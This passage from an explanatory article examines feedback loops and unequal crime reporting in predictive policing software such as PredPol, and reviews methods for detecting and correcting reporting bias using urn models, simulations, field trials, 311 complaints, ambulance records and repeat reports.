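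The algorithm would have sent police almost exclusively to lower-income, minority neighborhoods, where most of the recorded drug crimes were. The health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread. When Lum and Isaac also simulated officers finding additional crime in the places they were sent, the algorithm recommended those places even more strongly.

The law professor Andrew Ferguson objected in The Appeal's *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race* that this scenario was hypothetical because PredPol did not predict drug crimes or use arrests, and Oakland did not use PredPol. Isaac and Lum replied in the same outlet, in *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, that Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for the software before canceling. They had chosen drug crimes because police data on them can be checked against health surveys, and a similar check is harder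 to find for property or violent crime.

HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* also rejects the sharp distinction between arrests and reports. It explains that the Oakland data included drug incidents that led to no arrest, and that how much residents report can vary between neighborhoods, just as police attention does. That variation is a good reason to doubt that victims' reports are representative, but it doesn't show that they create a feedback loop.

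### How the loop works in an urn

Danielle Ensign and four colleagues explained the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, one officer covers two areas, A and B, and an urn represents the police database. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B.

1. Draw a ball at random, note its color and put it back.
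2. Send the officer to A if the ball was red and to B if it was black.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, add another ball of the same color.

The officer discovers nothing in the other area, however much crime happens there. At first, the model contains no reports from residents.

Suppose the two areas have equal crime and the urn starts with one red ball for area A and one black ball for the other area, so the officer is equally likely to go to either. If the first discovery is in A, the urn then has two red balls and one black, and the chance of going to A rises to two thirds. Another discovery in A raises it to three quarters. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

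Starting the urn with more past records makes the result less random but no more accurate. If it starts with 60 red balls and 40 black, A will probably end up with between 50 and 70 percent of the patrols, although it has half of the crime. The officer keeps finding crime in roughly the proportions of the old records because those records determine where the officer goes.

Unequal crime makes the outcome more extreme. Let the officer have a 10 percent chance of discovering a crime on a visit to A and an 11 percent chance in B. If x is the current share of red balls, then on average

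share of new balls that are red = 10x / [10x + 11(1 − x)].

When x is 50 percent, 47.6 percent of the new balls are red, which matches A's true share of crime. But x keeps falling. Once it reaches 47.6 percent, only 45.2 percent of new balls are red. The difference between the areas affects the data twice, through how often the officer visits and through what the officer finds. Ensign and colleagues prove that B eventually gets all the patrols.

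This can take a very long time, though. In this example, the number of red balls grows only as the 10/11 power of the number of black ones. An urn that starts with 10 of each would typically need about 30,000 discovered crimes before A's share fell to one third. With one visit a day, that would take nearly 800 years. The proof therefore shows the long-run outcome, but a small difference in crime wouldn't cause a sudden runaway.

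The feedback loop runs faster when the differences between areas are larger and old data are discarded sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug incidents, starting with 609 balls for one and 379 for the other. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the first area and 2.82 in the second, and gave every ball a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day. In proportion to its incidents, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but its share climbed toward 100 percent over 1,000 simulated days.

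### What changes when residents' reports go into the urn

Reports arrive from both areas, wherever the officer is. They therefore keep adding balls for the area that the officer neglects, which limits how far the urn can drift. With reports included, the average additions each day are

- red balls: w_r × r_A + x × w_d × d_A
- black balls: w_r × r_B + (1 − x) × w_d × d_B

Here r is the rate at which residents report incidents in an area, and d is the rate at which an officer who goes there discovers them. The weights w_r and w_d, which add up to 1, control how much each source counts. Only the discovery terms depend on x, so the loop operates only through them.

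Ensign and colleagues assume both reports and discoveries match the true crime rate in each area. The table shows the long-run share of patrols that goes to B under their formula for four pairs of areas.

| Crime rates in A and B | B's true share of crime | Discoveries only | Equal weights | Reports only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 50% | Depends on luck and past records | 50% | 50% |
| 10 and 11 | 52.4% | 100% | 53.6% | 52.4% |
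| 10 and 20 | 66.7% | 100% | 73.2% | 66.7% |
| 10 and 90 | 90% | 100% | 94.3% | 90% |

The loop disappears if discoveries have no weight, or if officers discover crime at the same rate in both areas. The researchers point out that a forecast is also less useful in the second case. The error is also small when nearly all the crime is in one area, since that area should get nearly all the patrols anyway.

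The researchers correctly conclude that reports can weaken the loop but not remove it, though the table suggests that reports weaken it a great deal. When B has twice as much crime as A, giving reports half the weight cuts the error in B's share of patrols from 33 percentage points to less than seven. If discoveries had only a tenth of the weight, which may be closer to the truth for burglary, B would get 67.5 percent of the patrols, less than one percentage point above its share of crime.

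PredPol's algorithm behaves less predictably than an urn model. When the researchers simulated it for a year at a time, training it on the previous 180 days of data, the split between the two areas varied widely from run to run. It still seemed prone to runaway feedback when the data included many reported incidents.

The proposed remedy is to discard some of the crimes that police discover before they are entered into the model. If police go to A on 90 percent of days and to B on 10 percent, the department would keep a random 10 percent of the discoveries from A and 90 percent of those from B. If both areas had equal crime and police made one discovery a day, 100 days would produce 90 records from A and 10 from B, and the filter would leave about nine of each. In simulations with this filter, the forecasts fluctuated around the correct split. The filter doesn't remove residents' reports,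 because the model is built on the assumption that they are already accurate.

### A stable forecast can be wrong

Ensign and colleagues call that assumption one of their most important, and note that actual reporting varies by area and type of crime. In the previous section's burglary example, residents reported 30 of 100 burglaries in area A and 36 of 60 in area B. If an urn contains only residents' reports, A's share of the patrols will settle at

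30 / (30 + 36) = 45 percent,

although A has 62.5 percent of the burglaries. No loop is involved. The urn reaches 45 percent from any starting point and stays there, because the patrols have no effect on the data. The Bogotá simulation had no loop either, since its patrols created no records, and its forecasts were still badly distorted.

Officers' discoveries can improve a forecast in this situation. If an officer stationed in an area all year discovered every burglary there, giving discoveries and reports equal weight would raise A's share to 60 percent, close to the correct figure. Actual patrols discover too few burglaries for this to work, but the example shows why excluding officers' records may not make the data more accurate. Those records contain some information about crimes that residents don't report, mixed with the effects of where officers go and whom they choose to stop.

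It is also unclear whom unequal reporting would harm. *Fairness in Algorithmic Policing*, a philosophy paper, accepts much of the companies' argument and calls the usual self-fulfilling prophecy objection inconclusive. For example, a thief's race can't influence a victim's decision to report a stolen car if nobody saw the theft. The paper suggests that a model trained on calls might instead underestimate crime in Black neighborhoods. It cites a 2016 survey in which 78 percent of White Americans but only 54 percent of Black Americans said they would "definitely" report a violent crime they witnessed.

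However, what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they actually do. The national victimization survey suggests the opposite pattern, with police hearing about a larger share of violence against Black victims than against White victims.

### How a loop can return

The companies' argument depends on keeping incidents that officers find themselves out of the data, and PredPol's customers did not always do so. Departments set up an automatic feed of crime reports. Experts and police told The Markup that this feed included incidents recorded by officers as well as those reported by the public. The deputy police chief of Elgin, Illinois, said that incidents that led to arrests at a low-income housing complex went into the algorithm along with 911 calls. Some of those arrests were for outstanding warrants and trespassing.

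Four agencies also used PredPol to predict drug crimes between 2018 and 2021, despite the company's advice. The agency in Piscataway, New Jersey, received nearly 9,600 of these predictions, and many of its other predictions were for drunk driving and traffic offenses, which officers often discover themselves. MacDonald said that PredPol told agencies to leave out crimes that depend on officers' discretion, but that the final choice was theirs. Piscataway's police chief did not recall receiving such an instruction.

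A loop could also form without any officer-initiated records if patrols make residents more willing to call, an effect that researchers in Minnesota called crime reporting inflation. Suppose areas A and B each have 100 burglaries a year, and residents report 40 percent of them without regular patrols and 48 percent with patrols. One year, by chance, A has 41 reports and B has 40, so the department sends its patrols to A. The next year, A has about 48 reports and B still has about 40. A will probably stay at the top of the list even though both areas have the same number of burglaries.

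This loop is weaker than the one in the urn, because A's reports level off at 48. Its strength also depends on how the department allocates patrols. If the department divided them in proportion to reports, each area would end up with about half. But forecasting software usually marks only the highest-scoring cells, so a small lead can decide where all the patrols go.

Deterrence has the opposite effect. If patrols prevented a fifth of A's burglaries, residents would report 48 percent of the remaining 80, or about 38. A would then have fewer reports than B, and the patrols would move. In this example, the loop lasts only if patrols prevent less than a sixth of A's burglaries.

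Patrols can also make people less willing to call, particularly if officers stop and search residents often. Reports would then fall, and the department might conclude that the patrols had reduced crime. The next forecast would send officers elsewhere, so this wouldn't be a runaway loop, but the call data would understate crime in the area they left.

### Three forecasting methods in Baltimore

The usual alternative to predictive policing is an ordinary hot spot map based on the same records, rather than the ideal system that many critics use for comparison. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used recorded crimes from Baltimore to compare PredPol's algorithm with two hot spot maps, a density map of the past month's crimes and another that started with a year of data.

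Each simulation covered 300 days, starting on January 1, 2019. The researchers tried all eight combinations of 40 or 400 officers, all crimes or only aggravated assaults, and data with or without residents' reports, and ran each combination 20 times. Every day, the chosen method assigned officers to neighborhoods, the officers detected some of the crimes there, and those crimes went into the data for the next day.

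PredPol did best on average. With PredPol, officers detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In six, the ratio of a neighborhood's share of police to its share of crime also differed least between Black and White neighborhoods. But the patrols became less even over time. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each measure got worse.

| What got worse over 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | One-year map |
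|---|---|---|---|
| Evenness of patrols across neighborhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 6 | 3 |

On the last day, the one-year map detected the largest share of crimes in six settings. The researchers warn that PredPol might lose its advantage in a longer simulation. Some racial gaps narrowed, but only where police had started concentrated in neighborhoods of one race and were shifting toward the other. If the shift continued, the gap could reopen in the opposite direction.

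The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the data included. With all crimes included, PredPol's patrols shifted toward White neighborhoods in most settings, but with only aggravated assaults, they shifted toward Black neighborhoods. The Oakland result therefore doesn't automatically apply to other cities or other crimes.

The simulation is less helpful for judging residents' reports. In the settings that included them, every crime had the same 40 percent chance of being reported, a figure calculated by weighting national reporting rates by Baltimore's mix of crimes. Because that chance didn't vary by type of crime or location, the results can't show the effect of unequal reporting. The simulation also treated the city's recorded crimes as all the crimes that took place.

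The simulation probably also exaggerates the loop. A single officer anywhere in a neighborhood had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime there, and three officers together had an 87.5 percent chance. Real officers detect a far smaller share of burglaries and thefts. The counts in the table combine settings with and without residents' reports, so they don't show how much the reports slowed the drift.

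### Field trials in Pittsburgh and Los Angeles

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020) considered the feedback loop when designing the trial with Pittsburgh's police described in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*. They forecast only homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, excluding domestic incidents. They chose these crimes partly because their reporting depends less on police presence than the reporting of minor or victimless offenses.

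One model identified chronic hot spots by averaging each small cell's serious violent crimes over the previous 12 months. The other, a neural network, was designed to predict temporary hot spots, where violence would rise above its usual level. Its inputs included past crimes and, as an early signal, 911 calls. The temporary hot spots moved around much more, covering 9 percent of the city over the year compared with 1.8 percent for the chronic ones. This makes patrols less likely to keep returning to the same places.

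The trial ran for 12 months from November 2017. The researchers divided each of the city's six police zones in half. They gave officers the hot spots in one half, asked them to patrol those spots when they had time, and withheld the hot spots in the other half for comparison. The two halves switched roles every week. At any time, the program covered half a percent of the city.

The patrolled hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison hot spots (about 71 compared with 95), a reduction of 25.3 percent. The reduction was 24 percent in chronic hot spots and 33 percent in temporary ones, but the second figure represents only five crimes. The effect was statistically significant for foot patrols but not for car patrols.

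Officers made four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols or in the half hour after them. Two were for minor drug offenses, and two followed 911 calls about domestic disturbances. So few arrests could hardly have inflated arrest data. Police policy probably mattered as much as the forecasts, since officers had instructions to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. A department that used the same maps to stop and search people would have generated many more records.

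The trial doesn't show whether the forecasts missed violence in places where people seldom call 911. Fitzpatrick and colleagues acknowledge that their data omit unreported crimes, and they recommend checking 911 calls for reporting bias. Unreported crimes also affect the measured 25 percent fall in crime. The true fall was larger if foot patrols made victims more willing to report crimes, and smaller if patrols discouraged them.

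An earlier trial in Los Angeles shows how quickly predictions could affect arrest data. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions received maps with 20 boxes to patrol, chosen by PredPol's algorithm on some days and by a human analyst on others. Brantingham and colleagues found about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's boxes as in the analysts'. If the algorithm had been trained on arrests, these results would have strongly favored choosing the same boxes again.

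The algorithm's boxes also had more recorded crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions, and lower in the third on days when officers used the algorithm (8.5 arrests per 100 crimes, compared with 14.9). The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly. This suggests the algorithm was no more biased than the analysts. But the analysts also relied on police information, so both could have overlooked the same neighborhoods.

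### What 5.9 million predictions show

Reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo obtained PredPol's predictions, which the company had left on an unsecured server. They analyzed 5.9 million predictions for 38 police agencies from February 2018 to January 2021 (The Markup, 2021). They counted the predictions in each census block group, then compared both the most-targeted 5 percent and the least-targeted 5 percent of block groups in each jurisdiction with the jurisdiction as a whole.

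| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 |

Low-income households were also overrepresented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions. Across all block groups, the number of predictions correlated fairly weakly with the share of White residents (typically −0.26) and the share of low-income households (typically 0.27).

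A block group is much larger than PredPol's 500-foot boxes, so some predictions may have been for places where few of the block group's residents lived. In Farmers Branch, Texas, for example, many predictions were for the parking lots of shopping centers and other businesses in richer, mostly White areas. The reporters also looked at individual blocks within 135 block groups whose populations had stayed fairly stable. In about two thirds of these block groups, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block nearby.

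MacDonald replied that if some areas received more patrol boxes, it was because residents "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". The Markup also quotes him as saying that changing the algorithm would reduce protection for the neighborhoods "with the highest victimization rates". These claims differ because a high number of reports may reflect more crime or more willingness to call. MacDonald cited a study linking poverty to crime, but a general link doesn't show how much crime any of these neighborhoods had.

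The reporters had no measure of true crime either, so their analysis shows who lived in the areas where the software sent police, but not whether those areas received too many predictions. In all 11 jurisdictions that provided detailed data, the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident. More crime, more calls or more police attention could explain that.

The Markup suggests that unequal reporting contributed, because national surveys show that White and wealthier victims of violence report it to police less often. But the racial gap varies considerably from year to year, and much of PredPol's work concerned burglary and vehicle crime. Figures on violence are weak evidence of how often victims report those crimes.

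Even a modest difference in reporting could matter because the software picks only the top-ranked boxes. If one area's boxes usually rank just above the cut-off and another's just below it, the first area will get nearly all the predictions even though their records are almost the same. In Elgin, the software made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for the low-income housing complex and 154 for a majority-White area a few miles away. The complex did not necessarily have 19 times as much crime, or even 19 times as many reports.

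The predictions also can't show that a feedback loop occurred, because that would require knowing where officers went. Only two agencies gave the reporters patrol data. One provided two days of it, and the other, in Plainfield, recorded officers responding to less than 2 percent of its predictions. The reporters found no strong link between predictions and arrests in the places they could check. If officers mostly ignored the predictions, the software could have repeated old patterns for years without making them worse.

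## Can the bias be detected and corrected?

Forecasters usually test a model on recent records that they kept out of its training. This held-out test shows whether the model has learned a lasting pattern or only memorized old data. It can't show that residents of one area report a smaller share of crimes than residents of another, because the training and test records come from the same residents.

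The test even rewards a model for copying the difference in reporting. Let λ again be the expected number of crimes in an area and r its reporting rate. If a model forecasts f crimes and the recorded counts follow a Poisson distribution, its average squared error is

rλ + (f − rλ)².

The first term is chance variation, which no forecast can remove. The second term is zero only if the forecast f equals rλ, the expected number of reports. In an area with 100 burglaries, 30 of them reported, a forecast of 30 has an average squared error of 30. A forecast of 100, the true number of burglaries, has an average squared error of 4,930.

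More test data won't reveal the bias. To find it, an analyst needs either information that the counts don't contain or an assumption in its place.

### Comparing complaints with inspected streets

Comparing reports with actual conditions is simplest when a problem stays in place until someone inspects it. In *Bias in smart city governance*, Kontokosta and Hong (2020) studied complaints about street conditions to 311, the non-emergency line, in Kansas City, Missouri. City inspectors had scored the pavement on 29,884 stretches of street from 0 (needs rebuilding) to 100 (new), so the researchers knew which streets were bad whether or not anyone had complained.

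They divided the city into squares 500 meters wide and calculated how many complaints each should have produced from 2014 to 2017:

expected complaints = (100 − average score) / 100 × u × street miles × land parcels,

where u is the citywide average number of complaints per mile per parcel. A square's reporting rate is its actual number of complaints divided by the expected number.

By this measure, 583 squares over-reported and 407 under-reported. Streets in the under-reporting squares scored about 20 points lower, equivalent to two more years of wear. Residents there rated their satisfaction with street maintenance at 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.91 in the over-reporting squares. Their median household income was $35,626, less than half the $76,768 in the over-reporting squares. Fifty-five percent of residents in the under-reporting squares were Black, compared with 11 percent in the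 over-reporting ones.

These results depend on the formula for expected complaints, which assumes complaints rise in proportion to wear, so a street that scores 40 should draw twice as many as one that scores 70. But if people mostly complain about a new pothole on an otherwise good street, the formula overestimates complaints from worn-out streets and wrongly classifies their residents as under-reporting.

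The formula also multiplies street miles by parcels, so a square with twice as much of both should have four times as many complaints. Multiplying them may explain much of the gap. In 2017, the average under-reporting square had 2.5 pothole complaints and the average over-reporting square had 3.1. The difference becomes tenfold only after dividing by miles and parcels. The satisfaction ratings don't depend on the formula, so they are better evidence that people with bad streets complained too little.

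Kontokosta and Hong then corrected the pothole complaints by multiplying each square's count by the ratio of its expected to its actual complaints. If the city allocated about 1,665 repairs, the poorest quarter of neighborhoods would get 413 based on raw complaints, 626 based on corrected complaints, and 543 based on inspection scores alone. The corrected complaints and the inspection scores both give these neighborhoods more repairs than the raw complaints do, but this agreement doesn't independently confirm the correction, because the correction uses the same scores.

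A correction based on one type of problem may also be wrong for another. In poorer neighborhoods, a smaller share of complaints were about streets and a larger share were about property conditions. A police department therefore couldn't use reporting rates for potholes to correct its burglary data.

### Comparing police and medical records

Past assaults can't be counted directly, but ambulance crews and hospitals treat some of the victims. *Tracking Violent Crime with Ambulance Data* (Sutherland, Strang and colleagues, 2021) checked whether ambulance records of violent injuries in the English cities of Birmingham, Coventry and Wolverhampton matched a police record of violence at about the same time and place. The table compares its results with those of two US studies.

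| Study area | Largest gap allowed between the two records | Medical records with a police match |
|---|---|---|
| English cities | Same postcode, 3 hours | 10% |
| English cities | Same 100-meter square, 3 hours | 24% |
| English cities | Same 200-meter square, 3 hours | 34% |
| Milwaukee, children only | 1,500 feet; 20 minutes for ambulance records, 24 hours for hospital records | 7% |
| Atlanta area, larger police jurisdiction | 100 meters, 4 hours | 8% |
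| Atlanta area, larger police jurisdiction | 500 meters, 8 hours | 17% |
| Atlanta area, larger police jurisdiction | 1,000 meters, 12 hours | 27% |

The Milwaukee results come from *Linking Emergency Care and Police Department Data to Strengthen Timely Information* (Hernandez-Meier, Xu and colleagues, 2023), and the Atlanta results come from *Proportion of Violent Injuries Unreported to Law Enforcement* (Wu, Moore and colleagues, 2019). *Intersection of Healthcare Crime Data* (Richards, 2026) cites research estimating that 10 to 20 percent of ambulance-attended violence appears in police data.

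In the English data, about 55 percent of the ambulance calls came from the police, so officers must have known about many of the incidents that had no match in police records. They may have recorded a different time or address, or decided that no crime took place. About a third of the matches that Sutherland and colleagues found were between records dated a day apart. Using a wider time window finds more of these pairs but also joins unrelated incidents, particularly in busy areas.

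Surveys also suggest that the match rates are too low. In the national victimization survey, the police learned of 60 percent of violent crimes that caused an injury in 2024. A study of assaults from 1993 to 2019, summarized by the Seattle injury research center HIPRC, found that victims who used police or medical services most often used both. Those who used only one more often used the police. Differences in definitions can also lower match rates. In Atlanta, Wu and colleagues compared hospital injuries only with police reports of aggravated assault, rape and homicide, so an injury that police recorded as simple assault counted as unreported.

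Medical records are more useful for finding places that police data miss. In Milwaukee, emergency department records showed a cluster of injured children at a school that did not stand out in police records. Police hot spots with a radius of 1,000 feet contained only about 10 percent of the incidents in the medical data. *Going Beyond the Blue*, a study of Seattle, also found that ambulance records added information about where violence occurred. In the Thames Valley in England, police did not know the location of nearly eight in ten assaults, according to *Overcoming unreported violence using place based ambulance data*.

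An analyst who used these comparisons to estimate neighborhood reporting rates would have to assume that injured people in every neighborhood are equally likely to use an ambulance or hospital. If people in one area avoid both doctors and the police, their injuries will be missing from both datasets, and the police data may look complete. *Outcomes, Data, and Indicators of Violence at the Community Level* adds that ambulance data cover only injuries needing immediate care, and that most cities have several ambulance providers, whose records may not be uniform.

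Many medical records also lack a usable location. Hernandez-Meier and colleagues could map only 48 percent of the emergency department's records in Milwaukee. In Atlanta, Wu and colleagues could map 41 percent of injuries from public places, and the hospital did not collect locations for violence in private homes. Medical data may therefore be weakest for domestic violence, and they do not cover burglary or theft. Gunshot sensors, another independent measure, cover an even narrower range of crimes.

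### What repeat reports reveal

When several people report the same incident, the number of repeat reports shows how readily people report it. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) uses repeat reports to estimate how quickly New Yorkers report problems with street trees. It proves that this is impossible without repeat reports, for the same reason that λ and r can't be determined from crime counts alone.

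The method assumes that once a tree has fallen, residents report it independently of one another, at a steady rate of s reports a day, until the city deals with it. The estimate then takes five steps:

1. Start a clock at the first report. Nobody knows when the tree fell, but this report shows that it exists.
2. Stop the clock when the city inspects the tree or works on it, or after a fixed limit such as 100 days.
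3. Count the reports that arrive while the clock runs, leaving out the first report and repeat calls from the same person.
4. For all similar incidents together, divide these further reports by the total days on the clock. This gives s.
5. Calculate 1/s, the average number of days between a tree's fall and the first report.

The count has to exclude the first report because every incident in the data has one. The rule for when to stop counting also matters, because if counting always stopped just before the second report, the count would always be zero, however eager people were to report.

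For example, suppose residents of two neighborhoods have each reported 20 fallen trees, and each tree is observed for five days, for a total of 100 days per neighborhood. If 50 further reports arrive in the first neighborhood and 10 in the second, s is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second, so the average delays are two days and 10 days. This calculation doesn't use the number of trees that actually fell.

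The same figures give an estimate of the share of trees that are never reported. If someone clears every unreported tree after five days, the chance that nobody reports a tree before then is e^(−5s), or 8 percent in the first neighborhood and 61 percent in the second.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to requests about street trees from mid-2017 to mid-2020. For one typical kind of hazardous tree, the estimated reporting delay was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For a typical root, sewer or sidewalk problem, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Some neighborhoods reported similar incidents three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, and larger shares of white residents and college graduates. Chicago also had large differences between neighborhoods, but not all of the same links with demographics. As a check, the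 researchers used the timing of storms, which shows roughly when trees fell.

The number of incidents per tree, a simpler measure, had a slightly negative relationship with the estimated reporting rates, so an analyst who took low counts as a sign of under-reporting would have tended to pick the wrong neighborhoods.

The main weakness is that most incidents have no repeat reports. To fit the data, Liu and colleagues assumed that about 66 percent of incidents could never get a second report, perhaps because a crew had marked the tree or the request was personal. The estimated delays apply to these incidents only if people first report them as quickly as they do the others.

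#### From fallen trees to crimes

Liu and colleagues say the method could work for 911 calls about incidents with several independent witnesses. Street fights and gunfire may qualify, but burglary usually doesn't, because often only the victim knows about it. Almost every reported burglary would then have just one report, whether victims reported 40 or 80 percent of burglaries.

A shooting is also over before the first call, so there is no period during which people keep coming across it, as they do with a fallen tree. An analyst could instead count the calls that each incident draws. If that number follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, then

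incidents with two calls / incidents with one call = m / 2.

If 60 gunfire incidents drew one call each and 15 drew two, a Poisson model gives a mean of m = 0.5 calls per incident. The share of incidents that drew no calls is then e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. Liu and colleagues took their idea from ecologists, who estimate the number of unseen species in a similar way.

This calculation fails if people's willingness to call varies too much. If half of all gunfire happens where nobody ever calls, those shots add nothing to either the 60 or the 15, and the estimate stays at 61 percent when the true share is about 80 percent. The estimate can also be too high, because a witness who hears a siren may assume that someone else has called, which makes second calls rarer.

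The dispatch center would also have to record which calls concern the same incident. Researchers who use calls to count crimes often remove duplicates, which discards the information this method needs.

### A model that estimates its own reporting rates

Wu and Frias-Martinez built the reporting rate into their forecasting model, a neural network that predicts which census tracts in Austin, Baltimore, Chicago and Minneapolis will be crime hot spots the next day. They trained it on data from the first seven months of 2020 and tested it on the remaining five.

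The network has two branches. The first estimates the true number of crimes from past recorded crime and from phone data on people's movements. The second estimates each tract's reporting rate from census data. For property crime it uses poverty and unemployment, and for violent crime it uses seven variables, including poverty and the share of foreign-born residents. During training, the network multiplies the two estimates and adjusts both branches until the product matches recorded crime. For the forecast, it uses only the first branch and marks tracts where the estimated true number of crimes is above average.

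Nobody measured the reporting rates, and they can't be calculated from recorded crime alone. The network relies on the assumption that the census variables affect reporting, while past crime and movement account for crime itself. If poor tracts actually have more crime, the network may treat their extra records as a result of better reporting and underestimate the true number of crimes. The first branch also learns from past recorded crime, which already leaves out crimes that people didn't report.

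Wu and Frias-Martinez compared the results with those of the same network without the reporting branch. They used four measures of fairness, such as the share of each racial group living in predicted hot spots, and compared Black, Hispanic and Asian residents with White residents in each city. Adding the branch narrowed the gap by at least 5 percent in 69 percent of these comparisons for property crime and 85 percent for violent crime. The network with the branch did better than one with a simple penalty for unequal predictions in 65 percent of comparisons for property crime, but only 40 percent for violent crime.

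Accuracy fell in most cases. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted hot spots that had recorded crime with the share of tracts with recorded crime that the model flagged as hot spots. A perfect score is 1.

| City | Property crime, without reporting branch | Property crime, with it | Violent crime, without reporting branch | Violent crime, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.576 | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.151 |
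| Baltimore | 0.405 | 0.386 | 0.410 | 0.366 |
| Chicago | 0.362 | 0.362 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| Minneapolis | 0.543 | 0.444 | 0.331 | 0.287 |

These lower scores don't necessarily mean worse forecasts of crime. As Wu and Frias-Martinez point out, a tract where people report little may be a true hot spot that is missing from the records. A network would lose points for correctly marking that tract, just as it would for marking the wrong one, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

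Some of the fairness measures have the same problem, because they count a prediction as a false alarm if nobody recorded a crime. Much of the improvement in fairness also came from placing fewer minority residents in predicted hot spots. This is puzzling, because Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research linking low income to under-reporting, so a correction should raise the forecast in poor tracts. Perhaps the network estimated higher reporting rates in the tracts where minority residents live. The new forecasts may distribute patrols more evenly, but there is no evidence that they are closer to the true pattern of crime.

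Using a survey to estimate reporting rates avoids part of this problem. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Toward a Better Estimate of Domestic Violence in America* uses the national victimization survey to model the share of domestic violence that goes unreported, then adjusts police counts for a single jurisdiction. If the model put the reporting rate at 50 percent, 500 recorded incidents would become an estimated 1,000. The adjustment assumes that local victims report as often as the national model predicts. If they reported only 25 percent of incidents, the true number would be 2,000, twice the estimate.

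Like the rescaling within each Bogotá district, a single rate for the whole jurisdiction would also leave the ranking of its blocks unchanged.

### Looking for unusual records

An analyst with no outside data can look for areas whose records seem odd. Valverde-Rebaza, Pérez-Collado and colleagues (2026), in *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting*, did this with 1.86 million records from Mexico City's prosecutor, covering crimes reported from 2016 to January 2025. They divided the city into 1,058 hexagonal cells, leaving out any with fewer than 30 records.

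They first described each cell by when its crimes happened, the mix of crime types, how long people took to report them, and similar features. A neural network then turned these descriptions into shorter lists of numbers, which the researchers used to find the 32 most similar cells, or peers, for each cell. Most peers were not close neighbors. Finally, they compared each cell's original description, or profile, with the weighted average profile of its peers:

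divergence = 1 − (cell's profile · peers' average profile).

The dot means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. A high divergence means the cell's records have an unusual pattern for a cell of its kind. For example, residents of similar cells might report most thefts within a day, while residents of this cell take a week.

The researchers flagged the 53 cells with the highest divergence. Of these, 45 stayed on the list when the researchers varied the number of peers from 10 to 45. They describe the results as a way to choose areas for further investigation, "rather than as direct evidence of underreporting". A business district or a change in police practice could also produce an unusual profile.

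The method assumes that under-reporting makes a cell look different from its peers, but often it may not. If residents report half as much of every type of crime at every hour, the mix of records stays the same, so the cell's profile hardly changes. And if all the cells in a peer group under-report in the same way, none will stand out. Valverde-Rebaza and colleagues acknowledge this second problem. To address the first, they separately compare a cell's number of records with those of its peers, but a low number may also mean less crime.

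Chance is another likely cause of high divergence. The five highest-ranked cells had only 32 to 45 records each, while the average cell had about 1,760. Spreading 33 records over 24 hours and many crime types will produce an odd-looking profile even if reporting is normal. The researchers argue that because the measure uses proportions, it doesn't simply detect low counts, but proportions based on 33 records are much noisier than those based on 1,760.

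One could test for this by splitting each cell's records at random into two halves and checking whether both halves flag the same cells. If they did, the list would be an inexpensive way to choose where to fund a victimization survey. Changing the number of peers doesn't test for this, because every version uses the same noisy records.

### When taking logarithms helps

Researchers also use police data to study what causes crime, and for that purpose they can sometimes remove the error without knowing its size. Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Measurement Error in Regression Models*, compared police records with survey estimates of property crime for 42 police forces in England and Wales. On average, police recorded about 35 percent of the crimes in the survey. The number missing grew roughly in proportion to the amount of crime, so recorded crime is again true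 crime multiplied by a rate, here the recording rate. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition:

log(recorded crime) = log(true crime) + log(recording rate).

If the recording rate is the same everywhere, the last term is a constant. A statistical model will absorb it into its baseline, and the estimated effects will not change.

If neighborhoods with a late-night bar have 120 thefts a year, otherwise identical neighborhoods have 100, and police record 40 percent of thefts in both, the data will show 48 and 40. A model of the raw counts would estimate that a bar adds eight thefts, when the true number is 20. A model of the logarithms would estimate a 20 percent increase, which is correct.

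The recording rate can also vary, and this mainly makes the estimates less precise if the variation is unrelated to anything else in the model. But suppose 120 thefts occur near bars and 100 occur elsewhere, and victims report 50 percent of the thefts near bars and 40 percent of the others. The records will show 60 and 40 thefts, so the model will estimate that bars increase theft by 50 percent, when the true difference is 20 percent. Taking logarithms can't separate a bar's effect on theft from its effect on reporting. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed no such relationship exists.

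Taking logarithms is less effective when recorded crime is a cause in the model, as in a study of whether crime makes people afraid. In simulations with about 40 percent of crimes recorded, using raw crime rates could exaggerate the effect of crime by as much as 100 percent. With logarithms, the estimate was typically about 20 percent too low. Errors in the crime data also distorted the estimated effect of neighborhood disorder, even though disorder was measured perfectly.

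In this kind of study, using logarithms may do more harm than using raw rates if recording varies widely, as it can for rare crimes or small areas, and crime forecasts often involve both. A small area may also have no recorded crimes in a given month, and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

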